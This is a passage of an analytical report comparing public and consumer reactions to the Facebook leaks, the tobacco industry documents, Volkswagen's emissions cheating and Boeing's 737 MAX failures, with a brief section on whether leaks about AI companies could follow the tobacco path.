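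These totals could still hide small losses. Wehner said that European growth tended to come from Eastern Europe and Turkey, so new users there could have offset people leaving in Britain or Germany. According to Facebook's *Form 10-Q* (2018), the counts also exclude people who used only Instagram or WhatsApp. Someone who cut their use from an hour a day to a minute still counted as a daily user, so the figures would show a mass departure but not a drop in the time people spent on Facebook.

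Consumer Reports found that one in ten account holders had stopped using Facebook after learning about Cambridge Analytica. If they had all been daily users and left for good, the company would have lost about 18 million daily users in the US and Canada, but it reported no loss. Unless new users replaced them, many of those who said they quit must have used Facebook only occasionally, soon returned, or overstated what they did.

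Advertisers stayed too, and advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2018 was 42% higher than a year earlier. In January 2019, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2019) concluded that the troubles of 2018 had had no lasting effect on Facebook's ability to increase usage.

### Why people stayed

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Hinds, Williams and Joinson interviewed 30 people based at a British university about online privacy for *It wouldn't happen to me* (2020). The interviewees had not deleted their accounts or rushed to change their settings, and they expressed little concern. Many considered themselves immune to ads tailored to their personality. The participants also had a poor grasp of how companies automatically draw conclusions from their data and their friends' data.

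That misunderstanding matters because most of Cambridge Analytica's data came from people who had never used Kogan's app. Someone who avoided quizzes would have wrongly felt safe.

Other participants saw a problem but thought it was too late or too hard to fix. A University of Bath blog post on the interviews describes people who felt that the damage was already done because outsiders had their data. Some felt "trapped" because social media kept them in touch with family and friends. Hinds and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to update their settings because data breaches and updates seemed "endless." These attitudes are close to digital resignation, a term that doesn't fit the participants who felt immune.

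Interviews with thirty people on one campus can't establish how common each attitude was, but they do show why trust can fall without use falling. Other research supports this. Southerton and Taylor's *Habitual Disclosure* uses interviews and photographs to study how young people become comfortable with social media again after a breach of trust. It emphasizes routine, because people who share things online every day come to see sharing as normal. In experiments, many people also ask for substantial payment to give up Facebook, which suggests that leaving would be a real loss to them.

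### What Frances Haugen's documents showed

Frances Haugen spent nearly two years at Facebook as a product manager on a team that countered election interference, as Li recounts in an article for the advocacy group Media Matters, *Facebook has been working hard to spin recent press around the company*. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left. On September 13, 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing a series based on them. Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

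The documents covered vaccine misinformation, political division and special treatment for celebrities, but the research on teenagers got the strongest reaction in Congress. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another presentation, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

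Facebook objected that the "one in three" covered only girls who already had body-image problems, and the slide's wording was indeed misleading. It added that for every problem in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12 in all, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research also relied on teenagers' own explanations of their feelings, which can't establish that Instagram caused those feelings.

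Lawmakers and lawyers cared about what Facebook knew as well as how strong the science was. The documents showed that Facebook's researchers had warned of harm while its executives were describing the products as safe or even beneficial. Outsiders could already study teenagers' mental health, but they couldn't see what the company knew. Wylie, by contrast, had worked for Cambridge Analytica, so he could reveal little about discussions inside Facebook.

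### What the public heard and wanted in 2021

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021) asked 2,200 adults on October 8–12 how much they had seen, read or heard about several events, including a six-hour outage that took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp the day before Haugen testified.

| Event | A lot (%) | Some (%) | Not much (%) | Nothing at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
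| Haugen's testimony | 21 | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| The Wall Street Journal's report on Instagram and teenagers | 12 | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| The outage | 34 | 31 | 15 | 20 |

More people had heard a lot about the apps' afternoon outage than about the company's research on harm to children. That is unsurprising, since users experienced the outage directly. Haugen's testimony also reached more people than the Journal's first reports on the documents, although the testimony was more recent when people answered the survey.

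Among Democrats, 28% had heard a lot about the testimony, compared with 17% of Republicans. The gap narrows if we include those who had heard "some", to 65% against 57%. Personal relevance seems to have drawn attention to the story about teenagers. Among parents whose children used Facebook or Instagram, 22% had heard a lot about the Journal's report, nearly double the share of all adults, though only 327 such parents took part. Adults under 35 were less likely than those 65 and older to have heard a lot about the testimony (18% against 29%), despite being closer in age to the teenagers in the research.

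The public broadly agreed with Haugen. Morning Consult's *Facebook’s Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021) describes results from the same month, in which 60% said Facebook didn't do enough to protect users. 77% wanted stronger protections for children on social media, and 68% wanted Facebook to publish its internal research. Fewer people, 52%, supported government regulation of social media companies in general. People seem to have been more willing to endorse specific protections than "regulation," a word that divides the parties.

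A CNN poll in early November found that 76% of adults thought Facebook made American society worse. Edwards-Levy and Agiesta report in *Three out of four adults think Facebook is making society worse* that 55% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted more federal regulation of the company. The parties were only seven points apart on regulation, but they had different complaints. Among Republicans, 82% thought Facebook made society worse, compared with 70% of Democrats. According to The Hill's *3 in 4 say Facebook is making society worse*, 54% of the Republicans who held that view blamed the way Facebook was run, while 61% of the Democrats who held it blamed the way some people used the site. Many Republicans already believed that Facebook censored them, and Haugen's disclosures didn't address that grievance.

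Among people who used Facebook at least several times a week, 44% wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of people who used it less often. The frequent users would have felt any change most, and they may also have had a better opinion of the company to begin with.

None of these polls shows that Haugen changed anyone's mind. CNN repeated a question from March 2019, and the share who didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for users had risen from 29% to 38%. But in that time the pandemic had also begun, and Facebook had suspended Trump after the Capitol riot. In April 2022, Pew found that 44% of Americans wanted more government regulation of major technology companies, down from 56% a year earlier. If Haugen raised support for regulation, the effect was too small or too brief to outweigh whatever was lowering it.

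Opponents also tried to discredit Haugen. Grow Progress' *Regulating Facebook* tested a message that called her a partisan activist who donated to Democrats. The message reduced support for regulation among Republicans, but a reply quoting a Republican senator erased the drop. Grow Progress sells this kind of message testing, so the result deserves some caution.

### Usage after the Haugen documents

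Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in late October 2021, again kept almost all of its daily users. It reported 196 million in the US and Canada for July to September 2021, 195 million for the next quarter and 196 million for the one after that. By the end of 2022 it had 199 million.

Facebook's daily users worldwide fell from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion in the last quarter of 2021. It was the first quarterly decline Facebook had reported, and Meta's share price fell by about 25% the day after the announcement. Wehner blamed competition and rising prices for mobile data in India, among other things. The decline came more from Asia, Africa and Latin America than from the countries where Haugen had received the most coverage, so a backlash against her revelations is unlikely to have caused it.

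However, these numbers are a poor test of the response to the most damaging part of the leak, the research on teenagers, because it concerned Instagram and Meta did not publish separate daily figures for that app. The combined count for all of the company's apps rose from 2.81 billion to 2.82 billion. That rules out a mass exodus, but the count would not show whether some American families took Instagram off their children's phones.

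Piacenza found that Americans' self-reported daily use of Facebook had not changed much by October 2021 either. Use among Generation Z adults had fallen from 44% in December 2017 to 38%, but younger people were moving to other apps anyway, so the scandals can't be blamed for the whole decline. People also didn't seem inclined to punish Facebook through its advertisers. The largest group said a company's advertising there would make no difference to how they felt about the company.

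### Penalties, laws and lawsuits

Regulators could punish Facebook over Cambridge Analytica because a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order already required the company to stop misleading users about their privacy. The FTC confirmed an investigation nine days after the first stories about Wylie. The investigation also covered other conduct, including Facebook's use of phone numbers for advertising. In April 2019, Facebook set aside $3 billion and told investors to expect a cost of up to $5 billion (Facebook, 2019). That July, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, by far the largest it had ever imposed for a privacy violation. The penalty was about equal to Facebook's profit in the second quarter of 2018, when the scandal was still in the news.

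California's privacy law owed more to public pressure. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began campaigning for a privacy ballot measure in 2017. Facebook helped fund the opposition until April 2018, around the time Zuckerberg testified. Mactaggart's campaign submitted more than 600,000 signatures in May. State legislators then offered to pass a privacy law if he withdrew the measure. He agreed, and they unanimously passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on June 28. It gave residents the right to see and delete the data companies held on them, and to stop its sale.

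The act cites Cambridge Analytica and says that people's desire for privacy controls had grown as a result. This is stronger evidence of a link between the leak and the law than timing alone. The scandal probably boosted the campaign, but the campaign had started before the leak, had a wealthy sponsor, and used paid workers to collect signatures. Congress, which had no comparable deadline forcing a vote, questioned Zuckerberg in two days of hearings but passed no general privacy law.

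Haugen's disclosures had a faster effect on the company's plans. Two weeks after the Journal's first story, before the public knew her name, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. At her hearing, senators from both parties agreed that new regulation was needed, according to AP-NORC's *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows*. The leaders of the subcommittee that held the hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

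Parents whose children had died after experiences on social media became some of the bill's most persistent advocates. They held up photographs of their children at a Senate hearing in January 2024, and Zuckerberg turned around and apologized to them. The Senate passed the bill that July by 91 votes to 3. House leaders raised concerns about free speech and never brought it to a final vote. Its sponsors tried again in 2025, but the bill stalled despite its broad support.

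States got further through the courts. In November 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports on Facebook's internal research. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others filed their own cases. They accused Meta of designing features to keep children hooked while misleading the public about the risks. By then the states had themselves obtained many more internal documents. They also claimed that Meta had received over 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts.

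New Mexico, which sued separately over child exploitation as well as mental health, took its case to a jury in early 2026. Jurors saw internal messages and research, and in March they found that Meta had violated the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a private lawsuit by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. Haugen's documents had given investigators a reason to demand more internal documents, much as Snowden's first document had helped the American Civil Liberties Union get its case heard.

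### Comparing the two responses

The leaks are hardest to compare on how many people noticed them. Most people in the British interviews knew of Cambridge Analytica, and most Americans had heard at least something about Haugen's testimony, but a few dozen interviews in one country can't be compared with a national poll in another.

Opinion appears to have turned more sharply in 2018 than in 2021. Facebook's long slump in Morning Consult's tracking began in March 2018. In October 2021, Piacenza concluded that early data made Haugen's revelations look like "just another drop in the bucket for most consumers." She was writing only two days after Haugen's testimony, too early to detect a slow decline like the one that followed the Snowden leak, but Pew's later figures on regulation show no sign of one.

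We can't detect a difference in users' private behavior after the two leaks. North American usage was flat after both. Pew found many users pulling back from Facebook in 2018, but without a matching survey from late 2021, we can't say whether fewer did so after the second leak.

The 2018 scandal prompted loud but mostly ineffective calls to quit Facebook, and it helped a California campaign that was nearly finished. After the 2021 leak, a smaller group of parents kept up pressure for years, and state lawyers took most of the other action. Haugen's leak probably drew a weaker immediate public response, but it led to a longer and broader legal fight.

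Habituation is one possible reason for the weaker response. The two leaks involved the same company and a similar audience, but they differed in other ways that could also explain it. Cambridge Analytica had taken data from ordinary adult users, while Haugen's most powerful evidence concerned teenagers on another app, so many adults may have felt that it didn't affect them. Some adults had also already turned against Facebook in 2018, which left fewer who could do so in 2021.

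The pool of users had also changed. People who quit for good over Cambridge Analytica could not quit again over the Haugen documents, and those who stayed had already tolerated one scandal. The remaining users would therefore have reacted less as a group even if no individual had grown more indifferent. To distinguish growing indifference from the change in who was left, researchers would have needed to follow the same people through both leaks, including those who quit after the first.

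## The leaked tobacco industry documents of the 1990s

The lawsuits that followed the Haugen leak are still under way, but the tobacco leak of 1994 happened long enough ago to trace its effects. Secret papers leaked from a cigarette company helped state governments win a $206 billion settlement, and a small part of that money paid for advertising that probably kept some teenagers from smoking. A measurable effect on smoking came about seven years after the first news stories.

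### From a law firm to the internet

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams to help sort millions of pages for its client Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US tobacco company. His job included flagging anything that could hurt the company in court. The firm laid him off in 1992, but he kept copies of thousands of pages. Williams was a heavy smoker, and the next year doctors diagnosed a serious heart condition. Cummings and Pollay recount in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that he blamed his condition on the stress of reading the documents and demanded a settlement from the firm, which sued him.

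In early 1994 Williams confided in Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi trial lawyer. In Frontline's interview *Richard Scruggs*, he said that he and Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, carried two huge boxes of the papers to Congressman Henry Waxman. A few weeks earlier, on April 14, the heads of seven tobacco companies had testified to Waxman's subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The New York Times published some of the documents on May 7, according to a PBS timeline. Five days later, about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, with only "Mr. Butts," the name of a cartoon cigarette, as the return address.

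Glantz put the papers in the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and sent private investigators to watch who was reading them, but in June 1995 the California Supreme Court refused to stop their publication. The library then posted them online. *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996) reports that internet users requested more than 52,000 documents in the first five weeks.

In the best-known document, a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, called nicotine addictive and wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine." He was more guarded about disease. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* shows that he assumed the US Surgeon General's committee would link smoking to lung cancer and emphysema, though he thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke played no part in cancer.

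Other papers showed that this was more than one lawyer's opinion. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), one of five articles on the documents in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, found that company employees had studied nicotine as a drug for 22 years. They had done little research on its taste, although the industry publicly described it as a component of flavor. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) found that lawyers had steered scientists away from certain research. This suggests that the companies feared the results and did not sincerely doubt the dangers of smoking.

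### What Jeffrey Wigand added

The papers ended in the late 1980s, but Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 to 1993, could describe what happened next. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the chief executive had said removing an additive would hurt sales, according to Muckraker Farm's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996). Scruggs said that Wigand "was able to bring the documents to life," although the company had hidden many of them from him.

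Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in November 1995 CBS cut most of his interview for fear of a lawsuit. Mississippi's lawyers questioned him under oath later that month. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony on January 26, 1996, and CBS aired the full interview nine days later. His account was easier to check than most insider warnings because readers could compare parts of it with the company's own papers.

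### Blaming smokers, distrusting companies

The leak could hardly persuade Americans that smoking was dangerous, because almost all of them already thought so. Gallup found that 96% considered it harmful in 1990 and 95% in 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Polls Find U.S. Is Unwilling to Force Tobacco's Last Gasp* reported that 79% already called nicotine addictive in April 1994, about three weeks before the first stories on the documents. The documents added evidence that a company had understood the danger while the industry denied it.

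In a March 1997 poll, 77% of respondents thought the tobacco industry had lied about health effects, and 84% thought it had internal documents proving that it knew of the harm. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll and published the results in *First Poll Since Liggett Settlement Shows Anger at Tobacco Industry Skyrocketing* (1997). The interviews began a day after Liggett, a small cigarette maker, broke with the industry and admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. Without a matching poll from before the leak in May 1994, we can't tell how much of the distrust came from the leaked documents.

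Distrust didn't lead people to excuse smokers. The Los Angeles Times asked who bore more responsibility for smoking, and Gallup later asked who was to blame for smokers' health problems. *Tobacco and Smoking* lists the later Gallup figures in its trend tables.

| Poll | Mainly companies (%) | Mainly smokers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, April 1994 | 23 | 64 |
| Gallup, May 1997 | 25 | 64 |
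| Gallup, September 1999 | 30 | 55 |
| Gallup, July 2001 | 25 | 61 |
| Gallup, July 2008 | 24 | 66 |

The first comparison is rough because the wording differed, but three years of revelations seem to have done little to make the public blame the companies more. The 1999 poll took place in the week the federal government sued the industry, and the shift toward blaming companies had largely disappeared by 2001.

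Support for making the tobacco companies pay depended on how the question was worded. In the advocacy group's March 1997 poll, 63% said companies should have to cover government health costs from smoking. Four months later, pollsters for NBC News and The Wall Street Journal asked whether companies should refund states for treating poor people with smoking-related diseases, and only 41% agreed. *Tobacco Issues* (Coleman, 1998), a collection of polls for members of Congress, also includes a 1998 question on which 63% said it would make little difference to their vote if their member of Congress opposed comprehensive tobacco legislation.

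The adult smoking rate barely changed at first, going from 25% in 1993 to 25.5% in 1994, then fell to 23.5% by 1999. CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* (2001) attributes the recent decline mainly to a 49% rise in cigarette prices between December 1997 and December 1999. Anger at a company also doesn't make nicotine easier to give up. In Gallup's 1999 poll, 76% of smokers said they would like to quit and 72% considered themselves addicted.

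### The road to the 1998 settlement

The states' legal campaign began before the leak. Mike Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer, had the idea for a state lawsuit in May 1993 after visiting a sick smoker in the hospital. Individual smokers had been losing in court for decades because companies argued that smokers had chosen to smoke. But a state that paid for poor people's medical care had made no such choice. Mississippi Attorney General Mike Moore said in the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms Top Threat* (1996), "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes."

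Before the lawyers sued, Scruggs hired a pollster, and the results were "fairly discouraging." They filed anyway, on May 23, 1994, in a court where a judge would decide the case without a jury. So they had planned the case without the documents and designed it to succeed without public support. The documents still made the case much stronger, because they gave the lawyers evidence of fraud before the companies had handed over anything.

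Only five states had sued the tobacco industry by the end of 1995. About 40 had done so by mid-1997, after Wigand's testimony and Liggett's first settlement with several states in March 1996. Both events probably encouraged the later states to sue, as did the growing prospect of a share of the money. In August 1996, a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker who had sued Brown & Williamson, and one juror said the leaked documents had affected the decision. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, lost $12 billion in stock market value within an hour of the verdict.

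In June 1997 the companies and the state attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion deal that needed approval from Congress. The companies abandoned it the following April after a Senate committee passed a tougher bill without the protection from lawsuits they wanted. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The companies promised those 46 states $206 billion, according to Gallup, and accepted limits on marketing, including bans on cartoons and billboards. They also had to publish internal documents online. Minnesota's own settlement had already forced them to release about 33 million pages, roughly 8,000 times as many as Glantz received. Cummings and Pollay say the early research on Glantz's box of documents made it easier for lawyers to obtain more.

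Federal regulation took longer. President Clinton said that published summaries of the documents had influenced his decision to propose regulating cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court blocked that plan in 2000, and Congress didn't pass a law allowing it until 2009. Gallup found that 52% of Americans disapproved of the new law and 46% approved.

### The "truth" campaign

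The 1998 settlement paid for a new nonprofit, the American Legacy Foundation, which launched a national campaign called "truth" in February 2000. It targeted 12- to 17-year-olds and built on a Florida program with the same name. The ads showed young people confronting the companies, rather than telling teenagers not to smoke, and used the industry's past statements about its marketing and the health effects of smoking. In one ad, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from tobacco. The ads could keep the companies' deception in front of teenagers for years, whereas news coverage of a leak usually fades.

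But the campaign also taught teenagers about the health risks, so its results can't show what the evidence of deception achieved by itself. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compared high-risk teenagers who remembered the ads well with similar teenagers who remembered them poorly. Those with better recall had 29% higher odds of believing that companies try to get young people to start smoking, and 84% higher odds of believing that smoking kills one in three people who start by age 18. The first figure may be lower because more teenagers already knew about the companies' tactics, or because the health facts made a stronger impression.

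The best-known evaluation is *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005). According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programs, the researchers used an annual survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1997 to 2002, and counted anyone who had smoked in the past 30 days as a smoker.

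They measured exposure in gross rating points, which multiply the percentage of the target audience an ad reaches by the average number of times it reaches them. If ads reach half of teenagers 20 times each, they earn 50 × 20 = 1,000 points. For each of the country's 210 television markets, the researchers added up the points from the launch until students took the survey. Students surveyed before 2000 had an exposure of zero. The researchers then tested whether smoking was lower where exposure was higher, controlling for students' backgrounds, local income and education, state cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

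A few months after its launch, the campaign showed little effect, but by 2001 its association with lower smoking was statistically significant. Between 1999 and 2002, smoking among the students fell by 7.3 percentage points, to 18.0%. The researchers estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points. The 1.6-point difference is about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

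### How much credit the campaign deserves

Youth smoking was falling by 3.2% a year before the campaign and by 6.8% a year afterward. The large price increases of 1998 and 1999 could explain some of the acceleration, because young people are sensitive to price. The best evidence that the campaign worked is that smoking was lower in places that received more of the ads, which a nationwide price rise can't easily explain.

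The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody assigned the ads at random. If the campaign reached rural areas less often, and more people there smoked anyway, heavier advertising would appear to reduce smoking even if it did nothing. Controlling for income, education and population should remove some of this bias, but it can't account for every school program or local smoking law. Students who had seen many anti-smoking ads may also have become less willing to admit that they smoked. The research team wasn't fully independent either, because Cheryl Healton was president of the foundation that ran the campaign when she, Farrelly and colleagues presented *Evidence of a dose-response relationship* at a public health conference.

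A 2009 follow-up by Farrelly and colleagues avoided one weakness by interviewing the same 8,904 young people every year. Every 10,000 additional rating points were associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. However, a later study of young adults between 2002 and 2017, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no link between exposure in 12th grade and starting to smoke by age 19 or 20. The paper suggests that the campaign's effects may wear off, or that television ads mattered less as teenagers moved to social media.

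Florida's experience also suggests that the message has to continue. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal et al., 2010) found that youth smoking was still falling in the first survey after the state ended its campaign. By the second survey, in 2006, it had risen among those 16 and older. Other changes in Florida could have contributed to the rise.

The national campaign seems likely to have had a modest effect, though 22% is probably too precise. Companies also raised prices, partly to cover the cost of the settlement. This may have reduced smoking too, but Farrelly's estimate leaves out that effect. Even so, one critic, the law professor Linda Eads, told ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* that the litigation was "a failure of historic proportions." Her view is easier to understand given how states used the money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among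 Youth*, which praises the "truth" campaign, says states severely underfunded prevention despite their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes.

### Could the same thing happen with AI?

The path from Williams's boxes to fewer teenage smokers had five steps, and AI companies' critics have a counterpart for only some of them.

| Step | Tobacco | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Papers showing that a company privately accepted what the industry denied | Partial: insiders have leaked documents, but labs also publish many of their own worrying findings |
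| Lawsuit | States sued to recover medical costs | Partial: families have sued over chatbots' alleged role in suicides |
| Money | $206 billion for 46 states | Partial: Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books |
| Sustained message | Years of "truth" advertising | Not yet: no comparable campaign paid for by a settlement |
| Behavior | Fewer teenagers smoked | Not yet: no single private choice would clearly reduce the danger |

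The states' lawsuits depended on medical bills. Mississippi sought the $940 million it had spent treating sick smokers, and decades of research linked their illnesses to cigarettes. A family suing over a chatbot can also identify a victim. But a state can't recover the cost of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a leak about future dangers would be less useful to lawyers unless it also showed that a company had misled customers, investors or regulators.

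A settlement doesn't automatically fund a public campaign either. The tobacco settlement set aside money for the foundation, while the payments in Anthropic's copyright case went to authors and publishers.

The last step may be the hardest to reproduce. A teenager who saw a "truth" ad could avoid most of the danger by not smoking, but avoiding a chatbot gives little protection against a dangerous model that other people build and use. An AI campaign would therefore need to persuade people to pressure companies or governments, and the "truth" evaluations didn't test whether advertising can do that.

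## Volkswagen and Boeing: how customers reacted to exposed deception and safety failings

Customers of Volkswagen and Boeing could act on their distrust more easily than smokers, who have to overcome an addiction. Someone who distrusted Volkswagen could buy a Toyota, and a nervous traveler could at least try to book a flight on an Airbus. However, most customers don't seem to have switched.

### How Volkswagen got caught

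Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars to Americans as clean. From 2008 it fitted them with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, than the law allowed.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, expected diesels sold in the US to be relatively clean because American limits were stricter than European ones. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' emissions on the road, and one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit. After the results came out in 2014, regulators pressed the company for an explanation. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

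An insider played a small part in August 2015, when a Volkswagen employee admitted the cheating to Californian officials against his supervisors' instructions. But the officials already had the test results, and the public heard the news from regulators. The case shows how customers respond to proven deception when there is no famous whistleblower to admire or attack.

### Volkswagen kept selling cars

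| Year | Volkswagen brand, US sales | Volkswagen Group, worldwide deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 367,000 | 10.1 million |
| 2015 | 349,000 | 9.9 million |
| 2016 | 323,000 | 10.3 million |
| 2017 | 340,000 | 10.7 million |
| 2018 | 354,000 | 10.8 million |

The Volkswagen brand's US sales fell by about 8% in 2016. Diesels had made up roughly a fifth of those sales, and Volkswagen had stopped selling them, so the decline was smaller than the loss of those cars alone would suggest. Discounts probably helped limit it. The Volkswagen group, which also owns Audi and Porsche, overtook Toyota that year to become the world's largest carmaker. Much of the group's growth came from China, where it sold hardly any diesel cars.

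Governments and courts punished Volkswagen far more than car buyers did. Its chief executive resigned within a week of the accusation, and fines, settlements and buybacks eventually cost the company more than $30 billion.

### Other German carmakers lost sales

Some American buyers also turned away from German companies that regulators had not accused. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design to study US sales of the other German carmakers, mainly BMW and Mercedes-Benz. It compared the change in their sales after the scandal with the change for carmakers from other countries, which the scandal should not have affected. The method works if both groups' sales would have followed similar trends without the scandal.

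They also modeled how buyers weigh price against a car's other qualities. In the model, the scandal lowered the average value buyers placed on the other German companies' cars by $2,057, which reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

Besides damaged reputation, a general move away from diesel engines could explain the decline, since BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold diesels too. Some people who abandoned Volkswagen presumably bought another German car, which would have raised those companies' sales. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated these effects separately and concluded that reputation was the main cause of the decline. Internet searches and the tone of social media posts about the companies also fitted that explanation.

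The size of the loss is much less certain. The earlier version put it at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, whereas 34.6% of BMW and Mercedes-Benz's 2015 US sales would be about 240,000 vehicles. Their combined sales fell by only about 5% in 2016. The larger estimate isolates the damage to reputation, so discounts or former Volkswagen customers could have offset some of it. But they would have had to offset a great deal, since the US car market barely grew that year. It seems likely that distrust spread, but the 34.6% figure deserves some skepticism.

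The buyers' suspicion had some basis. In 2020 Mercedes-Benz's parent company agreed to pay US authorities $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions too.

### Boeing's accidents and its whistleblowers

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) explains that Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software, called MCAS, to correct the effect on handling. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020.

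On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Everyone survived. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, and the FAA grounded most MAX 9s for several weeks.

The best-known whistleblowers mostly criticized other Boeing planes. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the company's 787 factory in South Carolina, had said publicly since 2019 that workers were fitting substandard parts. In March 2024, while he was giving evidence in a lawsuit against Boeing, he was found dead from what the coroner called a "self-inflicted" wound (Statista, 2024). Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee on April 17 that the company took dangerous shortcuts when building the 787 and 777. He testified that after he raised concerns for three years, people at Boeing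 told him "frankly, to shut up" (Rogelberg, 2024). Boeing disputed his claims and said the planes were safe.

### What travelers said and what they booked

While the MAX was grounded, most travelers told pollsters they would avoid it. *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020) describes a Bank of America survey from late 2019 in which only a fifth said they would fly on the plane as soon as it returned. More than two-thirds said they would wait over six months or never board it. In December 2020, Ipsos (2020) found that 26% of Americans were likely to fly on a MAX right away and 37% once it had been back in the air for six months.

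But the pollsters had just reminded people about the crashes. Kahn and Rucinski (2020) report in *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* that only 39% of respondents in the December poll said they were familiar with the crashes, down from about half in May 2019. Only 3% called the aircraft model their most important consideration when buying tickets, the same share that Ipsos (2019) had found less than two months after the second crash.

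Zhang also looked for avoidance of the MAX in advance bookings. American Airlines planned to switch some Miami–New York flights to the MAX in August 2020 without changing the timetable, so Zhang used online seat maps to compare the same flights in the two weeks before and after the switch. The average number of occupied seats differed by 0.64, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). After adjusting for price, weekday and departure time, Zhang estimated that MAX flights had 1.72 fewer occupied seats, which was weak evidence of avoidance (p = 0.08). Zhang found no evidence of avoidance on an Air Canada route between Calgary and Toronto.

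Seat maps leave out passengers who haven't chosen a seat, and the few people booking summer flights at the start of the pandemic may not have been typical. But actual flights provided similar evidence after the plane returned to service on December 29, 2020. ITTN's *Confidence in Boeing 737 Max Holding Firm* (2021) reports American's claim that 13 of its first 14 MAX flights were 90% full, compared with an average of 65% for most of 2020. The comparison favors the MAX because those flights fell around New Year. United's experience is more persuasive. It let passengers switch away from the MAX for free but ended the offer within months because, as a spokesperson told TravelGumbo, "Swaps were minimal."

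A flight can be full even when some people are avoiding it. In an article for INFORMS (2020), Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies aviation safety, pointed out that airlines' pricing software lowers fares on flights that people avoid, and the cheaper tickets attract less worried passengers. He also expected fear of the MAX to fade, as it had with an earlier jet, the DC-10. According to Zhang, bookings on DC-10 flights dropped substantially after a 1989 crash in Iowa but recovered within six months.

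Some travelers did try to avoid the MAX. In March 2019, Kayak, a travel search site, introduced a filter for excluding particular aircraft models. By May, its chief executive said use had leveled off as the news died down, according to Global News. In the days after the 2024 door-panel accident, use of the filter for MAX planes jumped to 15 times its usual level, Good Morning America reported, but Kayak didn't say how many people that was. 404 Media's *KAYAK Lets Users Filter Out Boeing 737 Max 9 Flights* calls the filter a "previously small feature," so the surge may have involved only a tiny share of travelers.

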